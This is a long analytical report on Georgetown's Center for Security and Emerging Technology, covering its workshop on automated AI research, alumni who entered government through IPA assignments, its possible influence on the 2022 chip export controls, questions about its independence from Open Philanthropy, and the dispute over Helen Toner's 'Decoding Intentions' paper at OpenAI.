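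Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence might not settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away inconvenient results. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, people who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while others could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. When models automate more tasks, skeptics can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to define and check.

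Participants also disagreed about whether AI that is very good at AI research would be good at much else. In many sciences, even the best experts need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. If AI can't get around this with simulations or automated laboratories, there will be a delay between automation inside AI companies and large effects elsewhere, which would give governments time to respond.

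Better measurements would help, but the most important are the hardest to make. Toner and colleagues ranked research tasks in order, starting with engineering, then running experiments, proposing ideas, and directing whole research programs. They knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or directing programs, so outsiders might see little sign of full automation of research until shortly before it arrived.

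### The evidence from 2026

So far, the evidence favors the people who expected fast progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the updated figures, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

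Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found that progress had clearly accelerated on several measures, and that this seemed to begin with the reasoning models of 2024. It cautioned that progress might not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The fizzle model still looks less likely than it did at the workshop, but none of these measurements can rule out a bottleneck that AI hasn't reached yet.

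In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) identify three claims in the letter: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, full automation would pose serious risks, and building the option to pace it is a good response. They find empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation but treat the resulting acceleration in capabilities as a separate matter. The employees use models that outsiders haven't seen, which makes them good witnesses on the first claim but gives them no advantage in judging whether governments could coordinate.

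People may still disagree about the consequences of full automation even if it arrives. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) what would follow if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more skeptical. This supports CSET's finding that the two sides would interpret the same evidence differently.

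The workshop didn't settle on strong policy recommendations. Participants were most interested in transparency, because outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. Companies could report sensitive details privately to the government and more general information to the public, and the law could protect employees who reveal dangerous but legal practices. Some participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally with agencies. Toner and colleagues warned that strict disclosure rules might make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what to share.

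Toner and colleagues' other options are closer to CSET's earlier work. If automated research depends on compute, chip controls could slow competitors' efforts to automate research on a large scale. Intelligence agencies could also collect information on foreign companies that disclose nothing. Saif Khan, the main author of CSET's early papers on chip controls, helped write the workshop report.

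## CSET staff who entered government

Saif Khan's career followed a path that CSET had planned for its researchers. On its third anniversary, CSET wrote that one of its aims in 2019 had been to prepare them for "policymaking careers of their own". By that anniversary it had employed 95 staff and 78 students, and it counted 19 of them, about one in nine, who had moved into public service. These careers may be the most direct way CSET has affected policy, because a think tank normally has to persuade officials to read its work but can skip that step when one of its researchers becomes an official.

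### Four ways into government

Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, a CSET senior fellow, joined President Biden's senior White House staff in early 2021. Others took ordinary agency jobs. Cindy Martinez, a CSET research analyst who had previously advised officials at the Department of Homeland Security, left to become a policy analyst at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

CSET also arranges public service fellowships with federal agencies. According to CSET's *Empowering Tomorrow's Leaders*, researchers take these fellowships toward the end of their time at the center, if one suits their career plans. The agency gets their expertise, and the researchers see from the inside how policy is made. CSET lists one current fellow, Josh Goldstein, at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Dahlia Peterson, who studied Chinese surveillance, has been a fellow at the State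 Department. An earlier program placed the analyst Tina Huang with a member of Congress prominent on AI, and she later said her work had led to legislation.

Khan, Ben Buchanan and Andrew Lohn went to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign and military policy, on temporary assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). These assignments have caused most of the controversy.

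### How an IPA assignment works

Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act in 1970 to strengthen state and local governments, partly by lending them federal staff. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes how the flow of staff reversed within about five years, as federal agencies began borrowing experts from universities. A 1978 law opened the program to some nonprofits as well.

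Buchanan's assignment is the best documented of the three, because a newspaper obtained records of it under the Freedom of Information Act and described them in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). It went roughly like this:

1. The agency and the home institution sign a written agreement. Matheny, by then at the White House, used one to bring in Buchanan from the center he had founded.
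2. The assignee remains an employee of the home institution but works for the agency. Buchanan took leave from his Georgetown professorship, and says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff.
3. The home institution usually keeps paying the salary and benefits, which can be higher than federal pay. Georgetown did this for Buchanan.
4. The two sides decide who bears the cost. The government reimbursed Georgetown at the end of each month. Under other agreements the home institution, or a donor behind it, covers some or all of the money.
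5. Federal ethics laws mostly treat the assignee as a government employee.
6. The assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more.

Much of the later argument depends on the fifth step. Criminal law bars officials from working on particular matters in which they, or an organization that employs them, have a financial interest. An assignee from Georgetown therefore couldn't help decide on a grant to Georgetown. But the ban generally doesn't cover the interests of the employer's donors. Buchanan could comply with the law while working on policies that mattered to CSET's main funder, and critics who object to this are objecting to the law.

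The arrangement is common. Cui and colleagues found that IPA assignees filled 12.3% of full-time positions at the National Science Foundation in 2022, and they cite an estimate that about half the staff of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, are on rotation through the program. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) listed 32 assignments between January 2021 and August 2022, 18 of them from organizations other than universities. It had also used the program under President Trump, with four assignees in 2020. (The 32 covers everyone over 19 months and the four is a count for one year, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.)

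Three assignments from CSET to the NSC are unremarkable by these standards. It also isn't unusual for assignees to have real authority. One at the Justice Department temporarily ran its Civil Rights Division. Cui and colleagues worry more about such cases, in which an assignee exercises powers that normally require Senate confirmation, than about experts who fill gaps in an agency's staff. Buchanan's case falls between the two, because his NSC job didn't require confirmation but gave him a part in deciding policy.

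### Where they went

These are the moves with a documented post:

| Person | At CSET | In government | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | Deputy assistant to the president, NSC technology coordinator and OSTP deputy director, early 2021 to June 2022 | Chief executive of RAND |
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | NSC senior director, later coordinator, for technology and national security, 2021–2025 | Head of national security at Anthropic |
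| Ben Buchanan | Director of the CyberAI project | NSC director for technology and national security, then White House special adviser for AI, 2021–2025 | Johns Hopkins University |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow | NSC director for technology and national security (there by early 2022), House China committee, adviser to the commerce secretary | IFP |
| Andrew Lohn | Senior fellow | NSC director for emerging technology, 2023 | Back to CSET |
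| Cindy Martinez | Research analyst | Pentagon policy analyst, by early 2022 | – |
| Dahlia Peterson | Researcher | State Department fellow | – |
| Josh Goldstein | Researcher | Fellow at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Still listed there |

Matheny held his three White House jobs at the same time, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024). Chhabra later held Matheny's job as coordinator. Buchanan had the same NSC title as Khan. He worked in the White House for all four Biden years, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. For part of Biden's term, then, the senior director for technology and at least two of the directors had come from CSET, which was barely three years old.

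IFP's biography of Khan, *Saif Khan*, also describes him as the commerce secretary's principal adviser on AI policy. He worked on chips at a think tank, in the White House, for a congressional committee and in the Commerce Department, which writes the export rules. While at the NSC, he also held a post at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory.

Lohn is the clearest example of the program working as its supporters describe. He went to the NSC under an agreement with CSET, returned, and now leads the CyberAI project that Buchanan once directed. Chhabra instead went to Anthropic, and testified on its behalf before a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Buchanan has disclosed that he advises Anthropic and other companies.

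People have also moved from government to CSET. Melissa Flagg was a deputy assistant secretary of defense before becoming a CSET senior fellow. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department when the October 2022 rule came out, sits on CSET's advisory board and gave the keynote speech at its 2025 symposium. Joel Meyer, another board member, came from the Department of Homeland Security and sells to civilian agencies as an Anthropic executive.

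### The Horizon fellowship

After researching talent at CSET, Remco Zwetsloot co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon recruits people with technical knowledge, trains them in policy, and places them in government offices and think tanks. CSET does the same for its own staff, but Horizon does it on a larger scale and as its whole purpose.

Open Philanthropy provided $2.9 million to start Horizon, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's senior director for programs had also worked at CSET, and Matheny sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the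 White House and the Defense and Commerce Departments.

Some of the fellows worked on chip policy. According to Horizon's profiles, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee supported export controls and another researched them at BIS. Senator Jim Banks, whose office hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

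Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funders have a stake. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and leaves fellows' work entirely to their hosts. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows are skeptical of export controls and of effective altruism. The balance between the parties is weaker evidence of neutrality than it may seem, because a funder that wanted tighter export controls could find supporters in both. But the Examiner found no case of a funder telling a fellow what to do.

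### Did CSET cause the October 2022 chip controls?

The argument that CSET influenced U.S. export controls rests on the timing of its research and the government roles of its former staff. By the end of 2021, Khan and his colleagues had published their papers on controlling chips and chipmaking equipment. By early 2022, Khan, Chhabra, Buchanan and Matheny were all working on technology in the White House. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of both chips and equipment to China. The Aspen Security Forum's biography, *Tarun Chhabra*, credits him with leading the development of export-control policy, and the news site Semafor called Buchanan one of the policy's key architects.

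Matheny left the White House in June 2022, four months before the rule, so he can't have taken part in the final decisions as an official, but he was there for some of the preparation. The article *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* describes a breakfast where he and Chhabra met Estevez, soon after Estevez took over export controls that spring. Chhabra stayed until the end of Biden's term, and several former officials told the same publication that his skill and determination were central to getting the chip strategy adopted.

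Estevez also remembers that the White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did. This strengthens the case that CSET's alumni influenced the rule, since they worked at the White House. The case that CSET's papers influenced it is weaker, because the rule controlled chips more broadly than the papers had proposed and went ahead without the allies. If the alumni were carrying out CSET's program, they changed important parts of it.

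There were also other reasons for the United States to do something like this:

- **Earlier restrictions.** During Trump's first term, as the South China Morning Post noted when Biden nominated Estevez, BIS hobbled Huawei by restricting American sales to it. In May 2020 it extended this to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. The October 2022 rule used the same legal device. The Netherlands had been keeping ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China since 2019. Officials in 2022 could have got most of the way by extending what already existed.
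- **The National Security Commission on AI.** Its final report of March 2021 recommended working with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced lithography tools from China. It would be a stronger rival explanation if it were independent of CSET, but Matheny was a commissioner, and CSET says its chip research contributed to the report.
- **Officials' own views.** National security adviser Jake Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, and he outranked everyone from CSET. Some of the alumni had also formed their views before they arrived there. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the interviewer recalls Buchanan writing about machine learning for policymakers at Harvard around 2016, well before CSET existed.

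Khan is a better example of CSET's influence than Buchanan. He had studied physics and worked as a lawyer for technology companies before CSET gave him the time and data to become a specialist in chip supply chains. Without CSET he probably wouldn't have been at the NSC in 2022, though whoever held the job instead might have reached similar conclusions.

Evidence of what these officials believed before they read CSET's work or joined its staff would help distinguish influence from agreement. The drafting record would help even more. Memos based on Khan's figures, or drafts that changed after he arrived, would be good evidence of CSET's influence, and a Commerce draft from before 2021 with much the same content would be good evidence against it.

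Only one detail in the rule might be traced specifically to CSET's papers. Khan had counted chips at 16 nm or below as state-of-the-art, and the rule applied its equipment controls to factories making processors at 16/14 nm or below. But chipmakers changed the basic shape of their transistors at about that point, so anyone who knew the industry might have drawn the line there.

Having former staff in government evidently didn't guarantee results when CSET wanted something the administration wasn't already inclined to do. For example, nearly all the nominations based on CSET's data for the list of STEM fields for foreign graduates failed, even with former CSET staff in the White House and at Commerce.

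CSET's own claims about its influence on export controls are fairly modest. In 2023, Dewey Murdick took partial credit for the CHIPS and Science Act and mentioned new frameworks for thinking about export controls, but he didn't claim credit for the October 2022 rule.

The evidence of CSET's influence is thin, so these conclusions are tentative. Some controls on advanced chipmaking would probably have come without CSET, given the Huawei precedent and Sullivan's goals. CSET probably affected how soon they came and how well the people writing them understood the technology, more through its alumni than through its papers. Later events fit this view but don't prove it. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that the second Trump administration gutted the NSC and lost much of its technical expertise.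 Some officials blamed this for the president's abrupt deals with chip companies. But the president had changed along with the staff, so it is impossible to say how much the experts' absence mattered.

### Senator Cruz's letters

On July 1, 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department about its use of IPA assignments. The committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, announced similar letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation.

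President Biden's executive order on AI had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and they had met the early deadlines after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that outside organizations had lent them the rest of the staff they needed. This was hard to check because agencies don't have to report IPA assignments to the government's personnel office. In the letter to Commerce, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he cited critics' fears, including those in a 2023 Politico investigation, that such fellows were shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". He concluded that large AI companies were in effect influencing the administration from the inside, and he asked for the names, duties and agreements of everyone on an IPA assignment.

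Cruz was right that the public knew too little about these postings, and requesting the agreements was a sensible way to find out more. But his conclusion went well beyond his evidence. Relying on press reports, he named Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as funders, but neither man was running a large AI company. The letter to Commerce doesn't mention CSET, Matheny or Buchanan, and it concerns the 2023 executive order, not the chip controls. Cruz also said the program gave agencies staff at no cost. That is true of some assignments, but the government repaid Georgetown for Buchanan's.

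That September, Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's part in drafting the executive order and to identify RAND staff who had worked with or for the government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). The question about drafting had some basis, since Matheny had said at an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action.

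### The Examiner's documents on Buchanan

The Washington Examiner applied the charge to CSET in April 2026, linking Moskovitz to the chip controls in two ways. First, he and Tuna financed Open Philanthropy, which supplied almost all of CSET's money, and Matheny and Buchanan came from CSET. Second, he was a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Buchanan then worked on chip controls, and Anthropic later supported them.

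Buchanan replied that he had spent his career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make AI safe. He said he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules". He pointed out that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the act to hire AI experts, and the OSTP figures confirm this. The Examiner acknowledged that his ties to CSET don't show that its donors dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

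The documents show that Matheny recruited a colleague from his old center and that Georgetown remained Buchanan's employer, but they don't show Moskovitz paying for Buchanan's government work. The argument is weakest on the order of events. Anthropic's support, as the Examiner presents it, dates from a letter to the Trump administration in early 2025, more than two years after the October 2022 rule. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reports that Anthropic asked that March for tighter chip controls and stronger security at AI laboratories. Anthropic could have endorsed the policy without having helped make it. It may still have profited, since the controls hold back Chinese competitors. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

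The Examiner adds that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". This refers to the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The administration announced in May 2025 that it planned to rescind that rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. Because the article has just credited Buchanan with the October 2022 controls, readers could easily think those were rescinded, but they remained in force.

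A separate concern, which IPA records can't resolve, is that an official who hopes to work for an AI company later has a reason to please it, regardless of who paid the official's salary. Chhabra's move to Anthropic raises this concern, but he had favored strong controls for years by then, and nobody has produced evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions.

Cui and colleagues would keep the program but make it easier to scrutinize. They would publish more information about senior assignees and require the department head to approve certain posts. If the White House had published Buchanan's agreement in 2021, the public could have seen from the start who employed him and who bore the cost. That information instead came out five years later, through a records request.

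## Independence from funders and distance from the AI risk community

The complaint about former CSET staff in government also applies to the center's current staff. If a think tank gets nearly all its money from one foundation, its advice may reflect what that foundation wants officials to hear. CSET presents itself as a neutral source of security analysis, but its main funder, Open Philanthropy, belongs to the AI risk community, the researchers, funders and organizations concerned mainly with catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

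A think tank can be independent in some ways and not in others, so it helps to consider separately who funds it, who picks its topics, who decides its conclusions and who gets hired. A group with a single donor may still write whatever it likes, and one with fifty donors may hire only people who already agree with them.

### Politico's investigation

The best-known version of the charge appeared in Politico in October 2023. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* argued that Open Philanthropy had built a network that was steering officials toward speculative dangers of AI and away from present ones, such as bias and misinformation. The article was mostly about the Horizon fellows, but it also named CSET, RAND and the Center for a New American Security. It reported that Open Philanthropy funded CSET "almost entirely" and that CSET's experts had testified to Congress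 about existential risk from AI.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that lawmakers might adopt the network's policies without knowing about the conflicts of interest behind them. "It's all kind of hidden," he said. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts paid by Open Philanthropy would promote licenses for advanced AI, which could protect companies like OpenAI and Anthropic from competition.

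Tessa Baker, replying for CSET, said that Open Philanthropy was the center's largest donor but that CSET kept "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. She added that some CSET researchers emphasized AI's existing harms. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that many of its AI policy grantees didn't particularly share its concern about catastrophe.

Politico made a good case about CSET's funding but offered little evidence about what CSET had told officials. Its main example was a Senate hearing in September 2023, where Dewey Murdick testified alongside a RAND researcher. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. She didn't name CSET, and the word would have described it poorly, since the Washington Post had reported the founding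 grant the day CSET launched.

### Who pays

CSET's 2023 donor list allows a rough check of whether its funding came "almost entirely" from Open Philanthropy. The list puts Open Philanthropy at $100 million or more, which matches the $101.92 million in its three recorded grants. The other donors appear in much lower brackets. One of them, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, had committed $5 million to CSET for research on AI and cybersecurity. The other donors together gave at least $8.8 million, counting Hewlett's $5 million and the bottom of every other bracket, and at most $22.4 million, counting the top of every bracket. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied between 82% and 92% of the listed money, so "almost entirely" is fair at the top of that range but a bit strong at the bottom.

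Later lists look quite different:

| List | Gifts counted | Open Philanthropy | Other donors of $1 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 annual report | Since the founding | $100 million or more | Musk Foundation, NobleReach Foundation, Hewlett Foundation |
| 2024 annual report | No period stated | $10 million or more | The same three, plus the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
| 2025 annual report | 2025 only | Not listed | Craig Falls, Google.org |
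| Funding policy web page | No period stated | $10 million or more | All six of the above |

CSET's 2024 and 2025 funder lists almost certainly count different things, so comparing them doesn't show that Open Philanthropy left and technology money replaced it. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024) records a $275,000 grant to CSET in October 2024, yet CSET's 2024 list put Hewlett above $1 million, which makes sense only if the list includes gifts from earlier years. Open Philanthropy's total appears to drop from $100 million to $10 million because the top bracket changed. The new bracket also hides how much larger Open Philanthropy's contribution is than any other funder's.

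CSET's 2025 list covers only gifts made that year. CSET said in 2021 that its funding would last through 2025, so it could have been spending Open Philanthropy's earlier grants without receiving a new one. CSET's *Funding Policy* includes donors from 2025 and still lists Open Philanthropy first.

But Murdick wrote in the 2023 report that CSET would diversify its funding, and by 2025 it had found at least two new donors of $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt gave between $100,000 and $1 million, while Apple and Nvidia gave less than $100,000 each. Richard Danzig, who wrote *Technology Roulette*, also gave a small amount. The brackets on the two lists allow a 2025 total of anywhere from $2.4 million to about $24 million. Open Philanthropy's grants averaged $14.6 million a year over seven years, so it isn't clear whether the new donors have replaced that money.

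The smaller entries also need some caution. The 2025 list shows the defense company Forterra giving at least $15,000, but the web page shows it giving less than that in total. They can't both be right if they count the same kind of gift.

### Who picks the topics

Under its funding policy, CSET bases its research agenda on questions that policymakers ask and gaps that its staff notice. Toner gave a similar account to Wiblin and Harris in 2019, saying that much of the early work was about competition between the United States and China because officials kept asking about it.

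Open Philanthropy supported CSET's general operations. In The Hoya's *CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self-fund through 2025*, Baker said Open Philanthropy could trust CSET to pursue the mission stated in the grant agreement. On this account, the funder approved a broad mission and left CSET to choose the studies.

Hewlett's first grant was more specific. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019) describes it as $2 million for a program on AI and cybersecurity that would begin with an introduction to the subject, AI in cyberattacks, AI in cyberdefense, and the risk of accidents in cyber operations. CSET may well have proposed these topics itself, since foundations often base such descriptions on the applicant's plan. Google.org's money is also for a specific project, Project ATLAS. A think tank that replaces one general grant with several project grants depends less on any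 one donor, but its staff may have less freedom to choose what they study.

CSET also describes itself as independent of government. This is harder to accept for its choice of topics, because the policy gives officials' questions a large role in setting the agenda. If officials are preoccupied with China, CSET will probably study China, regardless of who funds it.

### Who decides the conclusions

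I would expect a funder that dictated CSET's conclusions to get more consistent ones.

Researchers at CSET have publicly disagreed about whether the chip controls work. CSET's survey of AI researchers found more concern about talent than about compute, whereas many people in the AI risk community hope to govern AI by controlling compute. CSET promoted the survey as a "counternarrative", and Murdick warned in the same report that policy discussion of compute and AI governance could drift toward groupthink.

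These examples are better evidence of independence than a spokesperson's assurance, and nobody has produced a case of a funder changing a CSET finding. But they can't rule out subtler effects. A researcher who knows where the money comes from may avoid a subject without being told to, and outsiders wouldn't see this because the report would never be proposed.

CSET's conflict-of-interest rules address some concerns about its independence. Employees must disclose outside relationships and financial interests to their managers, who record them in a register and review them twice a year and when new projects start. A manager can require a disclosure in the report or take the employee off the project. The register is internal, so readers depend on CSET to apply the rules well.

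CSET also states that it doesn't advocate for policies, though its publications may include researchers' own recommendations. The distinction makes little difference in practice, because CSET is trying to change policy even if it takes no institutional position. Its staff have formally opposed a proposed visa rule and argued in a newspaper against a moratorium on state AI laws. Toner told ChinaTalk that CSET seeks out the relevant policymakers, briefs them and works with their teams on legislation.

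### Who is hired

Open Philanthropy's influence is easiest to see in CSET's early leadership. Its grant depended heavily on Matheny, whom Politico called a luminary of the effective altruist community, and Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also paid some CSET fellows' salaries through Horizon. According to a 2022 document, the fellowship welcomed candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks but didn't require any particular worldview.

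Most of CSET's staff came from outside the AI safety community, and the staff as a whole did not share Open Philanthropy's views. Toner told ChinaTalk in 2025 that she was from that community but that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change everything. Murdick, who led CSET for four years between Matheny and Toner, had made his career in government data analysis.

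### How CSET kept a security identity

CSET's founders made it look and work like a Washington security institute. Georgetown's name helped, as did hiring people from government. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that government experience visibly changed how people approached a problem. Staff from the intelligence agencies brought that experience and some of the agencies' habits. Toner told ChinaTalk about CSET's discussions of whether its experts should build personal followings online, and joked that some of them would rather be shot than go on Twitter.

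The founders also chose products that officials could use soon. In 2019 Wiblin asked Toner whether CSET thought about machines that could reason generally and take on new tasks as people do. She said this was interesting to read about on weekends, but she didn't consider it in her day job and it wasn't really "in our wheelhouse". CSET worked on near-term decisions. Some of its most useful products have been very plain. According to Toner, one agency used a CSET explainer on generative AI and large language models to decide which terms to put in an influential policy document.

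CSET's vocabulary suited the same audience. Toner suggested mentally replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" to see whether a claim still made sense, and she preferred comparing AI to electricity than to nuclear weapons. She advised newcomers to "marinate in the national security world" and learn its concerns. By 2025 she wanted CSET to do more work on the most advanced systems, but she called this "frontier AI" rather than AGI, which she considered a messy, contested concept. She also argued that the gap between existing and hypothetical systems had narrowed enough for CSET's methods to apply.

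The one large exception was Hannas and Chang's team, which studied China's pursuit of AGI and so wrote about it repeatedly. CSET apparently found it acceptable to discuss AGI when describing China's plans, even though the idea seemed too speculative for its work on American AI.

### Concealment, translation or a different purpose

CSET's funding, at least, was never secret, though a suspicious reader could take all this as a disguise for a project about catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grant and classed it under risks from advanced AI, and Wiblin told his listeners that CSET's biggest donor also supported his own organization. Venkatasubramanian's complaint is stronger if it is about what busy people notice, because an official who knew CSET only as a Georgetown think tank could easily have missed why its main funder had created it.

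Another possibility is that CSET's founders translated their concerns for an audience that wouldn't otherwise have listened. Toner came close to describing this in 2019. She recalled reading that Robert Kennedy had influenced decisions during the Cuban Missile Crisis because he thought more about civilians than the others in the room. She thought people who understood technology and cared about good outcomes could do something similar on a smaller scale by bringing slightly different considerations to ordinary decisions.

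Her testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that year shows how such translation can work. She warned the commissioners against treating AI as a "widget" to lock inside American borders. She argued that restrictions would drive away researchers and cause the United States to lose its lead. Someone worried about an arms race might have welcomed the same advice for other reasons.

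For much of CSET's staff, security seems to be the actual purpose. Most of the center's output can't be explained as AI-risk concerns put into national-security terms. Studies of green cards, PLA contracts and cybersecurity jobs would be strange priorities for people who mainly feared losing control of AI.

CSET's grant proposals and progress reports to Open Philanthropy would help settle the matter. If they made the same claims as the public papers in different words, that would suggest translation, but aims that contradicted what CSET told officials would be concealment. The change in donors offers a weaker test. If CSET studied advanced AI mainly to please Open Philanthropy, this work should have shrunk when the grants stopped. But in a year with no listed gift from Open Philanthropy, CSET held its workshop on automated AI research and planned to expand its work on frontier systems. This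 suggests that the interest comes from Toner and her colleagues, although the hope of another grant could also explain it.

### What the AI risk community thinks of CSET

Some donors in the AI risk community treated CSET as part of that community. According to EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended CSET as one of four organizations in its report on safeguarding the long-term future. The forum also lists three charity reviews from 2020 and 2021 under CSET's name. Two are annual comparisons of AI alignment charities by a writer called Larks, and the third is Nuño Sempere's evaluation of organizations concerned with the far future. Of these, only Founders Pledge's recommendation is necessarily an endorsement, and it was last updated in December 2020, before the chip controls.

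Members of this community usually worry that CSET's attention to China feeds an arms race, which is nearly the opposite of Politico's complaint. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk remembers people asking him whether just talking about competition with China would accelerate it. Toner replied that they had overlooked the wider context, in which security officials were already organizing their work around China and AI was only one part of that.

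In November 2025, Wiblin asked Toner in an interview for 80,000 Hours how she felt in hindsight about CSET's influence on export controls. She still thought the case was solid for the controls on chipmaking equipment, which CSET had recommended, because they kept China dependent on American chips without antagonizing it much. She was less sure about the later controls on chips, but said some people who focus on AI wrongly describe them as "a bolt from the blue". China had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would try to cut it off, and the first Trump administration's actions against ZTE and Huawei had confirmed that assumption.

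Toner is right about the order of events. Beijing had been trying for years to end its dependence on foreign chips. Her claim that the equipment controls caused little antagonism is harder to believe, and Wiblin questioned it too.

Toner also told 80,000 Hours that the public case for the chip controls had changed. The government first emphasized military uses and human rights abuses, but neither usually requires huge clusters of data-center chips. She thought limiting China's ability to build very advanced AI was a more sensible rationale. Even if that was the real aim all along, as a critic might suspect, her account is evidence about the government's explanation more than CSET's, since CSET had prioritized controls on chipmaking equipment.

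### "Decoding Intentions"

Toner's seat on the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit led to the most public dispute about CSET's independence. She joined the board in 2021, in an unpaid, part-time role. In October 2023, while she was still a director, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels.

The paper asks how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. A promise alone is cheap. A costly signal is a statement or action that will cost the sender money, reputation or political support if the sender doesn't follow through. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner discuss four ways to send one:

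- A sender can tie its own hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- It can sink costs by spending something at the start that it can't recover.
- It can accept installment costs, which it will have to keep paying in the future.
- It can accept reducible costs, which it pays at the start but may offset later through its own actions.

The paper then applied this to AI companies. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a "system card", a long document about the model's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them. The paper found that researchers valued the card but that it did little to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety. ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed it by setting off a rush among competitors. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly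 capable product. The paper credited Anthropic with showing that it was willing to avoid frantic corner-cutting, but found that hardly anyone noticed the signal because Anthropic had explained the delay deep inside a long document.

That November, The New York Times reported that Altman had reprimanded Toner for a paper that seemed to criticize OpenAI and praise its rival. He told colleagues that the paper was damaging while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. OpenAI's leaders then discussed whether to remove her.

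On November 17, Toner and three other directors voted to remove Altman instead. He returned within days, and she left the board. In a 2024 interview on The TED AI Show, she said that after the paper came out, Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She also said the directors had already been seriously discussing whether to fire him, so the paper didn't start the dispute.

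Altman had a reasonable point about her two roles. Few companies would want a director to publish an unfavorable comparison with a competitor, and a reader might wonder what she knew from board meetings. CSET's current rules allow a manager to take someone off a project for this kind of reason, and her coauthors could have written the comparison without her.

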